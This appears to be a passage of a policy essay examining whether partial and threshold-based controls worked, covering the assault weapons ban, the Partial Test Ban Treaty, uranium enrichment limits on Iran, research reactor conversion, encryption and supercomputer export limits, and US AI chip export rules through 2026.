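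Congress let the ban expire in September 2004, and later researchers have concentrated on mass shootings, where large magazines should matter most. According to the Koper report, in 15 mass shootings from 1984 to 1993, attackers with assault weapons or large magazines shot an average of 29 people, compared with 13 in the other cases. DiMaggio and colleagues (2019) examined 44 mass shootings between 1981 and 2017 and found that mass-shooting deaths were 70% less likely while the federal ban was in force. This is a large effect for a law that left most of the banned guns in circulation. The study compares periods without a control group, and a few very deadly attacks after 2004, including those in Las Vegas and Orlando, strongly affect the result.

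Comparing states helps to separate the effects of the law's two parts. Klarevas, Conner and Hemenway (2019) studied attacks that killed at least six people and found them more than twice as common in states that allowed large magazines. This suggests but does not prove that magazine bans reduce such attacks, because states with bans differ from other states in many ways. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that reviews studies of gun laws, calls the evidence on how assault weapons bans affect mass shootings inconclusive, but finds limited evidence that magazine bans reduce them.

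We would expect that difference if most of the listed features only helped identify dangerous guns and didn't make them more dangerous. Supporters of the ban argued that a pistol grip helps a shooter control rapid fire, but a bayonet mount doesn't affect how many people a gunman can shoot. Magazine size affects how long he can fire before he has to reload. In 2020 Koper estimated that magazine limits might cut deaths in mass shootings by 11% to 15% at most.

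## Did partial nuclear agreements reduce the dangers they aimed at?

START II's limit on multiple warheads never took effect, but several other partial nuclear agreements did. One of the earliest, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, prohibits nuclear explosions in the air, in outer space and under water but allows them underground.

### Moving nuclear tests underground

Nuclear tests in the 1950s scattered radioactive material, known as fallout, far beyond the test sites. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini, in the Pacific, with about twice the expected force. Its fallout contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and its crew well outside the exclusion zone, according to Physics Today's *The first nuclear test ban treaty*. That year India made the first proposal for an agreement to stop testing, according to NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT)*. Parents worried especially about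 strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body treats like calcium, because children who drank contaminated milk stored it in their bones and teeth.

Governments first tried to ban all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on how to check for underground ones. Other countries could detect an explosion in the air by collecting its debris. A small underground explosion might look like an earthquake on the instruments of the time, so the United States and Britain wanted to send inspectors to investigate suspicious tremors. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, indicated in December 1962 that he might accept two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted more, and the talks stalled again. Thirty-four US senators proposed a partial ban instead in May 1963, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed one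 on 5 August.

The treaty therefore separated banned tests from permitted ones by what each side could detect from outside the other's territory. An underground test is legal only if its radioactive debris stays within the testing country's borders, and other countries can also check this from a distance.

The treaty's preamble says the signatories wanted to end radioactive contamination of the environment and also hoped to stop all nuclear tests and end the arms race. The treaty's record on contamination is very different from its record on testing and the arms race.

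| Measure | Up to 1963 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Average person's yearly radiation dose from test fallout | About 0.11 millisieverts, at the 1963 peak | About 0.005 millisieverts by 2000 |
| Tests above ground or under water by the three original signatories | More than 400 | None |
| All tests by the three original signatories | About 590, or 32 a year | About 1,200 by 1992, or 41 a year |

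Fallout declined quickly. Scientists were already tracking it, and the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Fallout Program Quarterly Summary Report* (1964) tabulates radioactivity in milk, tap water and the upper air. The amount of strontium-90 settling on the northern hemisphere each year fell by more than 90% between 1963 and 1967. Tests had also nearly doubled the carbon-14 in the northern atmosphere, and oceans and plants absorbed about half of that excess within roughly a decade. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency says that very little radioactivity from the tests of the 1950s and 1960s can still be detected.

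Any long pause in testing would have produced much of this decline, because half the strontium-90 remaining in the upper atmosphere came down about every ten months. The three countries had paused voluntarily in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, the United States soon followed, and 1962 became the busiest year of testing in history. None of the three has tested in the atmosphere since signing the treaty, so the treaty probably deserves credit for making the halt last.

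France and China did not sign the treaty. France exploded more than 40 devices above the Pacific between 1966 and 1974, and China exploded just over 20 in the air between 1964 and 1980. A Chinese test in December 1966 appears to have added a substantial amount of strontium-90 to the air near the ground. Still, the two countries' tests accounted for only about 7% of the explosive power of all atmospheric tests, so their refusal to join did limited damage. France moved its tests underground after Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice, which suggests that the treaty had made atmospheric testing harder to defend even for countries that had not signed it.

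Weapons development hardly slowed. EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* notes that underground testing increased after the treaty. In late 1963 the United States added Pahute Mesa, a remote plateau, to its Nevada test site so it could conduct larger underground explosions. Over the following decades, weapons designers used underground tests to develop new warheads, including compact ones that let a single missile carry several.

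The share of the danger that substitutes bring back, r in the earlier accounting rule, was close to zero for fallout because underground tests released little radioactivity outside the test sites, although a few leaked. For the arms race, r was close to one because designers could learn most of what they wanted to know from underground tests.

### Did the partial ban delay a full one?

Critics of the treaty argue that it made a full ban harder to achieve. Fallout was the main reason ordinary people cared about testing, and once it declined, so did the protests. President John F. Kennedy had also won over military leaders and sceptical senators by promising a vigorous programme of underground tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty did not open for signature until 1996, and it is still not in force because nine of the countries that must ratify it have not done so.

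Defenders of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty reply that nobody was offering a full ban. Negotiators had tried for years to agree on one and failed over inspections, so the realistic alternative was more testing in the air. The treaty also showed that the superpowers could reach an agreement less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. It may have made it easier to negotiate the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. It also required any member that became a nuclear power to test underground, which is more difficult. India, a member, tested underground in 1974.

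The defenders seem right about 1963. Public pressure was at its height then and had still not overcome the dispute over inspections. The critics have a better case about the 1970s, when improved earthquake monitoring made underground tests easier to detect. The three original signatories negotiated seriously over a full ban late in that decade but gave up, and few voters noticed. If people had still been finding strontium-90 in their milk, those governments might have lost more public support by giving up. Nobody can test this, and the argument also assumes that a possible full ban would have justified another decade of fallout.

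### Why 20% is most of the way to 90%

The test ban prohibited one way of testing a weapon and allowed another. Prohibiting nuclear weapons while allowing nuclear power is harder, because the same machines can make material for both.

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, which can sustain the chain reaction that releases nuclear energy. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. *Enrichment* means raising the share of uranium-235. Most plants do this with centrifuges, which spin uranium in gas form so that the slightly heavier uranium-238 moves outwards. Each machine separates the two forms only slightly, so the gas has to pass through many in turn.

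Most power stations use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%. The IAEA classes uranium enriched to 20% or above as highly enriched, and weapons designers prefer about 90% or more. Reactor fuel is closer to weapons material than it looks from these percentages, because most of the effort comes at the beginning. Sébastien Philippe, a nuclear security specialist, explains in WTOP's *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran’s nuclear program faces scrutiny* (2026) that the early stages take the most work because there is so much more uranium-238 to remove.

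Counting atoms shows why. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. If a plant could keep all 7 and remove only uranium-238, it would have to discard about 860 atoms to reach 5% uranium-235, another 105 to reach 20%, and only about 27 more to reach 90%. Real plants lose some uranium-235, and physicists measure the effort with a more complicated quantity called separative work, but the pattern is similar.

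The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, calculated that 71% of the separative work needed to make weapons-grade uranium is already complete in ordinary reactor fuel. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts the share at about 90% for uranium enriched to 20%. For uranium enriched to 60%, the highest level that Iran has stockpiled, Holdren calculated 97%, while Goldston (2026), in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, calculated 99%. These two figures differ partly because Holdren measured the work needed to reach 93% enrichment and Goldston the work needed to reach 90%.

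| Enrichment level | Typical use | Share of the work to weapons grade already done |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Power stations | 71% |
| 20% | Research reactors | About 90% |
| 60% | Very few civilian uses | 97–99% |

A government that agrees to enrich uranium to no more than 20% concedes much less than it seems to. Lowering the limit from 60% to 20% removes less than a tenth of the total work needed to reach weapons grade, while lowering it from 20% to 5% removes about twice as much. Even a country that stops at 5% has already done most of the work.

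A cap on enrichment level also needs limits on the size of the uranium stockpile and the number of centrifuges. The enrichment percentage reflects how much work has gone into each kilogram, but a country with a very large stock of reactor fuel might be closer to a weapon than one with a few grams of highly enriched uranium. The number of centrifuges determines how quickly a country could do the remaining work.

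The nuclear industry is also moving closer to the 20% enrichment line. World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* describes growing interest in fuel enriched to between 5% and 20%, which some new reactor designs need. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute notes that the IAEA has historically treated 20% as the point where uranium becomes directly usable in weapons, but that in theory the danger begins lower. The line is therefore partly a convention, and it was easier to defend when hardly any commercial reactors needed fuel enriched to near 20%.

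Countries can have nuclear power without enriching uranium. A few large producers do most commercial enrichment, and most countries with reactors buy their fuel. Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's only nuclear power station, at Bushehr, and takes it back after use. Reactors also produce plutonium, the other main material for nuclear weapons, but extracting it from used fuel requires a separate plant, which Iran doesn't have. Governments can therefore separate most of the nuclear power industry from weapons by limiting who enriches uranium, though this is harder with countries that insist on enriching their own.

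### The limits on Iran

Iran says it enriches uranium for peaceful purposes. The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003. Holdren points out that before the 2025 attacks, Iran's enrichment plants were too small even to keep the Bushehr reactor supplied with fuel. He thinks Iran most likely had several aims, including the option of making weapons, insurance in case Russia stopped supplying fuel, and a start towards fuelling its own reactors later. If Iran's aims were mixed in this way, inspectors could not have settled whether the programme was peaceful or military, even with perfect access.

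In 2015 Iran made an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China that mostly avoided this question. It set numbers. Arms Control Association's *The Status of Iran's Nuclear Program* lists the main limits:

- Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% until 2031.
- It would keep no more than 202 kilograms of uranium at that level until 2031.
- It would enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of an old type and at a single site, until 2026.

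Iran also accepted much closer inspection, including of the workshops that made centrifuges. In return, other countries lifted sanctions.

The negotiators chose these numbers to lengthen Iran's *breakout time*, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the agreement, American officials had put it at two or three months. Under the limits it would be at least a year for at least ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). That would give other governments time to notice and respond. Breakout time is an incomplete measure because it leaves out the further steps needed to build a weapon and assumes that a country uses its declared plants. American officials thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones.

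Iran kept to the central limits while the agreement held. Twice in 2016 it slightly exceeded a separate limit on heavy water, a material used in some reactors, and then corrected this. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and brought back sanctions. A year later, the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) reported that Iran had continued to comply and that the IAEA had verified this.

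Iran then broke the limits one at a time. Lincy and Milhollin (2025), in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, give the dates.

| Date | What Iran did |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Enriched above 3.67%, to as much as 4.5% |
| August 2019 | Exceeded the limit on its stockpile |
| January 2020 | Announced that it would no longer limit its centrifuges |
| January 2021 | Began enriching to 20% |
| February 2021 | Stopped the extra inspections |
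| April 2021 | Began enriching to 60% |
| June 2022 | Removed monitoring equipment installed under the agreement |

By May 2025 Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, about 40 times the old limit. The US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran's breakout time was "probably less than one week". When Israel attacked in June, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%, less than 5% of its stock of enriched uranium gas. Goldston calculated that this contained about half of the separative work (the effort spent on enrichment) in Iran's possession.

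The timing of Iran's actions is fairly good evidence that the agreement restrained it. Iran stayed within the main limits for more than three years, including the first year after the United States left, and its breakout time shrank only after it abandoned them. It is less clear how long the restraint would have lasted. The limits were due to start expiring in January 2026, after which Iran could lawfully have shortened its breakout time. Capping uranium also could not remove Iran's weapons expertise, and critics pointed to documents Israel revealed in April 2018, which indicated that Iran had tried to preserve that expertise after 2003.

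Once Iran had broken the limits, returning to them would not have restored the original protection. State Department officials concluded that a return would have lengthened Iran's breakout time but left it under a year, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. Even if Iran had diluted or exported its uranium, its engineers would have kept that knowledge. The better centrifuges also need less space, so a secret plant could be smaller and harder to find.

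### From inspections to air strikes

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board found that Iran had broken its basic inspection obligations, which are separate from the 2015 agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants and ended the inspections. Before the attacks, the IAEA had visited Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026).

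In September 2025 Iran agreed to a plan for resuming inspections, and it let the IAEA visit some undamaged sites. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that Iran stopped carrying out the plan after the United Nations reimposed sanctions later that month. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and they struck nuclear sites again. That June, in a memorandum with the United States, Iran reaffirmed that it would not procure or develop nuclear weapons, but according to The Business Times, negotiations on restrictions never got underway. Iran's restraint therefore depended on that promise, with no agreed numerical limits and almost no inspectors to check compliance.

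The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, the first such referral in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, 2026). Inspectors visited Bushehr that month, but it runs on Russian fuel enriched to only 4.5% (JNS, *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material*, 2026), so it was not the site that worried them.

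In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it could not establish where the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium were, or what had become of another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material. The agency could not conclude that Iran had kept all of this material in peaceful use, which does not mean it had evidence that Iran had diverted any. It was also increasingly concerned about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026) reports that inspectors had planned to visit the plant on the day the bombing started and still did not know its exact location. Iran said that talks about inspections could not resume while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities again.

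Some evidence is more reassuring. American and Iranian officials said in 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment, and Iran's foreign minister said the uranium was under rubble. In October the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026).

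The strikes almost certainly reduced how much uranium Iran could enrich, at least for a time, but their effect on the danger of an Iranian bomb is much harder to judge. Iran had already done nearly all the enrichment work on its 60% uranium, so if it recovered the material, it could enrich it to weapons grade with a small fraction of its former centrifuges. Holdren thinks Iran's reasons for wanting a weapon are surely stronger than before the 2026 war. Under the agreement, other governments could estimate the danger in months of breakout time. By November 2026 they could not make a comparable public estimate, because nobody outside Iran could confirm what it still had.

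### Changing the fuel in research reactors

Scientists use research reactors to run experiments and make radioactive materials for medicine. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union supplied many countries with reactors that ran on highly enriched uranium, some of it weapons-grade. Universities and institutes soon held bomb material under much weaker security than an army would provide.

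In 1978 the United States began a programme to convert these reactors to low-enriched fuel, which is enriched to below 20%. Engineers developed fuels that packed more uranium into the same space, so many reactors could keep running at about the same power. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) describes the aim as making a bomb much harder to build, perhaps too hard for anyone but a state. The main concern was theft by terrorists.

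The results are substantial. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) counts a converted reactor facility at Kyoto University as the 111th that its programme has converted or confirmed as closed. An earlier NNSA total included five plants that make medical materials, so the number of reactors is probably slightly lower. *The Final Stretch* (2020), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reports that 33 countries and Taiwan had got rid of all their highly enriched uranium by 2020, and that the removals came to nearly 7 tons.

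Old reactors also close when their owners run out of money or experiments, so not every closure was a success for the programme. But closing a reactor does not remove its fuel. Venezuela's research reactor shut down in the early 1990s, yet about 13.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium stayed there until a joint team removed it in 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (2026). The uranium remained a danger for more than 30 years after the reactor stopped being used for research. The programme deserves credit for removing material like this, whatever the reason the reactor closed.

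The IAEA counted 72 research reactors that still used highly enriched uranium, compared with 71 that had converted to low-enriched fuel and 28 that had shut down, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors*. NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* explains that some of the remaining reactors have unusual designs or need to perform at a level that no approved low-enriched fuel can match. In February 2026, engineers in Kazakhstan were still developing fuel for one such reactor, according to the National Nuclear Center of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *Advances in IGR Reactor Conversion Program* (2026).

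The amount removed is also small beside what governments keep. The National Academies put civilian stocks at slightly more than 60 tons and military stocks at 20 times as much, or about 1,200 tons. But a few kilograms at a lightly guarded university may be easier to steal than tons at a military base, so the programme probably reduced the risk of theft by more than the share of the world's uranium it removed would suggest.

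Reactor conversion has been easier to sustain than the limits on Iran. Most reactor operators wanted to do science, so they lost little by switching from weapons-grade fuel once a substitute worked. The United States paid for much of the work. A country that has sent its highly enriched uranium away also cannot reverse the decision within months unless it has its own enrichment plants.

The 20% line protects well against thieves, who have no centrifuges and so cannot do even the last tenth of the enrichment work, but much less well against a state that can enrich uranium. Tehran's research reactor originally ran on weapons-grade fuel from the United States, and Argentina later helped Iran convert it to fuel enriched to just below 20%. In February 2010, with that fuel running low, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 20% itself, which Arms Control Wonk's *Iran to Enrich 20 Percent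 LEU* (2010) called bad news. Converting the reactor had made its fuel far less useful to a thief, but it had also given Iran a civilian reason to do about nine-tenths of the work towards weapons-grade uranium.

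## Can exports be controlled by a performance limit?

The cap on Iran's enrichment was a *performance threshold*, a numerical limit. Governments have used similar limits to decide which products companies may sell abroad. These limits are appealing because a seller can measure a product before shipping it, without having to guess what the buyer intends. But they are subject to *threshold drift*. Technology improves while the number stays the same, and once ordinary products pass it, the limit no longer separates dangerous goods from harmless ones.

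### Forty-bit encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. On a computer the key is a string of ones and zeros, or bits. Anyone without the key can try every possible key in turn, so the key's length determines how long the search might take. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number, so there are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys.

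At the start of the 1990s the United States treated encryption as a munition. Its intelligence agencies relied on reading foreign communications, and they worried that hostile governments, terrorists and criminals would get encryption the agencies could not break. From 1992 companies could easily export common kinds of encryption software if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. The limit did not apply inside the United States, so Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else.

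The 40-bit limit was low to begin with and soon became outdated. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, found a 40-bit Netscape key in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student in California, found another 40-bit key in three and a half hours. By then the government had raised the limit to 56 bits, at first only for companies that promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

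Strong encryption was also on sale elsewhere. A 1999 survey from George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of them strong. American software companies complained that they were losing customers to foreign rivals, and campaigners challenged the rules in court. In January 2000 the government began letting companies export encryption with keys of any length to most customers, after a technical review.

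The limit probably did little against the people it was aimed at, since a careful spy or terrorist could buy a foreign product. It may have done more to keep ordinary foreign traffic readable, because most people used whatever encryption came with their browser, but only the intelligence agencies know how useful that was.

### Weak versions that outlived the rule

Netscape's engineers had built the export limit into SSL, the protocol that protected web connections, so that a browser and a server could agree on weak encryption if one of them was an export product. After 2000 hardly anyone needed this option, but many servers continued to support it. In 2015 and 2016 researchers announced three flaws, called FREAK, Logjam and DROWN, that sometimes let an attacker use the old weak option to read a connection that should have had strong protection.

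| Flaw | Announced | Share of encrypted sites with trusted certificates at risk | Share of the million most popular sites at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | March 2015 | 36.7% | About 10% |
| Logjam | May 2015 | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| DROWN | March 2016 | 22% | 25% |

The FREAK figures come from scans by a team at the University of Michigan. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian and colleagues, 2015) gives the figures for Logjam, and *DROWN* (Aviram and colleagues, 2016) gives those for the DROWN flaw. Many sites had more than one of the flaws, so the shares cannot be added.

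Export policy was one of several causes. FREAK also depended on mistakes in browser software, and DROWN on servers that still accepted a version of SSL that had been obsolete since the 1990s. Website operators had had 15 years to switch the weak options off. The researchers did not report widespread attacks. But without the export limit, nobody would have had a reason to design the weak options. The sites at risk from FREAK included that of the National Security Agency, previously one of the main supporters of export limits. The accounting rule used for other cases would not count this harm, because it fell on people the government had wanted to protect.

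### Computers that kept passing the limit

The United States also restricted exports of fast computers, which can help a government design nuclear weapons and break codes. It measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or Mtops, and divided countries into tiers. China, Russia, India and Pakistan were in the third tier. The table gives the speed above which a civilian buyer in those countries needed an individual licence.

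| Limit announced | Mtops |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 16 months. Officials had little choice but to raise it, because ordinary computers kept exceeding it. In 1999 an Apple television advertisement showed tanks surrounding the new Power Mac G4, because the desktop computer was fast enough to count as a supercomputer under the export rules.

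*Building on the Basics* (1995), a study of these controls by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, argued that such a limit makes sense when it is above the speed of machines too common to control and below the speed that important military work requires. As common machines improve, the gap between those speeds narrows. Computers below the limit could already do much of the military work, since American designers had produced most of the country's nuclear warheads with computers slower than a good desktop machine of the late 1990s. Buyers could also link many ordinary computers to match the speed of a restricted one. Raising the limit therefore gave up little protection.

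### What the first AI chip rule measured

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. BIS wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that it did so because China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, to design and test nuclear weapons and missiles, and to monitor its citizens.

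Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, also told companies about a broader aim. In some basic technologies, the United States would no longer settle for a small lead over its competitors but would try to keep "as large of a lead as possible". In December 2024 BIS tightened the rules to delay China's advanced AI and impair its chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

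The controls could achieve one of these aims without the other. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips, so a shortage can hinder it. A missile designer or a team working on radar jamming might need only a small fraction of that number, and a government that gives its armed forces priority can supply them even during a shortage.

BIS set a numerical performance limit because it doubted that controls based on a chip's intended use would work. China has a policy of removing barriers between civilian and military research, so an American seller could not easily tell which chips would end up in weapons. Kendler said the controls depended on the chips' technical properties and used no definition of AI.

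The rule covered a chip only if it could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Communication speed mattered because training a large model means dividing the work among many chips, which must constantly exchange results. BIS later expressed the computing limit as *total processing performance* (TPP), which is trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers being processed. The original limit is therefore 300 × 16 = 4,800.

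### Chips built just under the line

The rule restricted only chips that met both thresholds, so a designer could escape it by falling below one. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, cut the communication speed of its restricted A100 from 600 gigabytes a second to 400, according to Fudzilla's *Nvidia modifies H100 to sell it to China*, and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It then made the H800 by cutting the communication speed of its newer H100 by about half. Nvidia correctly described the A800 as meeting the government's "clear test", as AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* reported. Buyers lost some communication speed but almost none of the processing power they wanted for AI.

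BIS changed the measure in October 2023. It said chips below the first limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications, according to Export Compliance Daily. The new rule dropped the communication test, so chipmakers could no longer avoid the controls by slowing a chip's links. It also added *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

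SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* explains that the density test is meant to stop companies from getting around the TPP limit by selling several small chips for the buyer to connect. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and an area of 814 square millimetres. If Nvidia cut it into quarters, each piece would have a TPP of about 3,950, below the limit of 4,800. But each piece would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be about 19, far above the new ceiling of 5.92. A chip can now avoid the controls only if its performance is low for its size, which makes it expensive to use in large numbers.

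The strictest controls apply to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and to those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second band covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia soon had products that fell outside both bands. The figures for the first three chips below come from Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*. The density limits do not apply to the RTX 4090D because it is a gaming card.

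| Chip | TPP | Density | How it stayed under |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP below 2,400 and density below 3.2 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.13 | Density below 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP below 1,600 |
| RTX 4090D | 4,707 | – | TPP below 4,800 |

The RTX 4090D gaming card replaced the RTX 4090, which had a TPP of 5,285. Buyers could recover the difference in performance by running the new card faster than its standard setting, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon'*. A card for playing video games needed an export version, which is a sign of threshold drift.

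American gun makers had similarly redesigned their products to get around the 1994 assault weapons ban, but processing power is more closely related to what a chip can do than the banned features were to what a gun could do. Nvidia designed both the A800 and the H20 to fall just within the export limits of the time, but its Chinese customers lost much more performance after 2023. The A800 had nearly the full power of the chip it replaced, while the H20 has less than a sixth of the total processing performance (TPP) of an H100.

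The second measure also left a gap, because the rule set no limit on how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory. Running a finished AI model depends heavily on that speed. The H20 can fetch 4 terabytes a second, more than a standard H100, so it is much better at running models than you would expect from its TPP. The rules of December 2024 restricted exports of fast memory chips, but not of memory already packaged with a processor.

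### Reversals over the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 to China. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December President Trump went further and said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory.

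*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) compares the best Nvidia chip sold in the United States with the best one Nvidia could export. Under the rules in force for most of 2025, the domestic chip had 23.6 times the TPP of the exportable one. Once Nvidia could export the H200, the ratio fell to 3.54, the same as under the original 2022 rule. TPP measures theoretical peak performance, which real programs rarely reach.

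The H200 still needed a licence, but in January 2026 BIS stopped refusing applications by default and began to judge each one separately, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports. Sales to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for use in the United States. An independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25% tariff when they passed through the country. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

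By then China was the main obstacle. American officials had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but deliveries were still negligible in July 2026 (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). China let the first chips in that August under its own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that buyers had American permission for up to 100,000 chips each but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because China would not admit them.

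On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China, but gave no reason. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. Three days later the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The United States has never approved sales of Blackwell, the generation after the H200's, to China, and Nvidia has since moved on to another, Rubin.

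Trump suggested in an interview that month that China might be allowed to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they would no longer be the most advanced (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). That would replace a fixed limit with a moving one. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubles about every 1.4 years, so the best chip becomes roughly seven times as fast in four years. A fixed limit therefore becomes stricter compared with what Americans can buy, and sellers press the government to relax it. A moving limit keeps the gap about the same, but China eventually gets every chip.

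### Renting chips instead of buying them

A company in China can use a chip without importing it, by renting one in a foreign data centre and sending it work over the internet. As the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies could apparently rent chips they were not allowed to buy, because BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes.

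In January 2025, the Biden administration had tried to deal with diversion through other countries with a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce it, then left the question of renting open for another 18 months.

A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know the centre will provide Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing. Companies also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is American-owned. The rule formally ended the January 2025 system.

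The new limit applies to the combined performance of the chips instead of to each chip, so companies can no longer avoid it by linking weak chips together. Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is enough to run models for many users, but well short of the few thousand chips that the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly used to train a leading model. The limit covers a single data centre or several that share work, so a company might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected ones. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, so it depends partly on what the computing is for.

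Enforcing this is harder than measuring a chip's performance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of how governments might check on AI chips, points out that export controls assume somebody can verify who is using a chip after its sale, notice when it moves to another country, and stop people from renting equivalent power. The controls do not provide these abilities. Under the new rule, a data centre must find out who ultimately owns its customers, and its suppliers are expected to check that it does.

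### How much computing power China has

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power of the world's known AI supercomputers in March 2025, and China about 15%. The data covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese companies had become more secretive, so the estimate for China could be too low. The gap also doesn't measure the effect of the controls, because American companies would have spent more on data centres than Chinese companies even without them.

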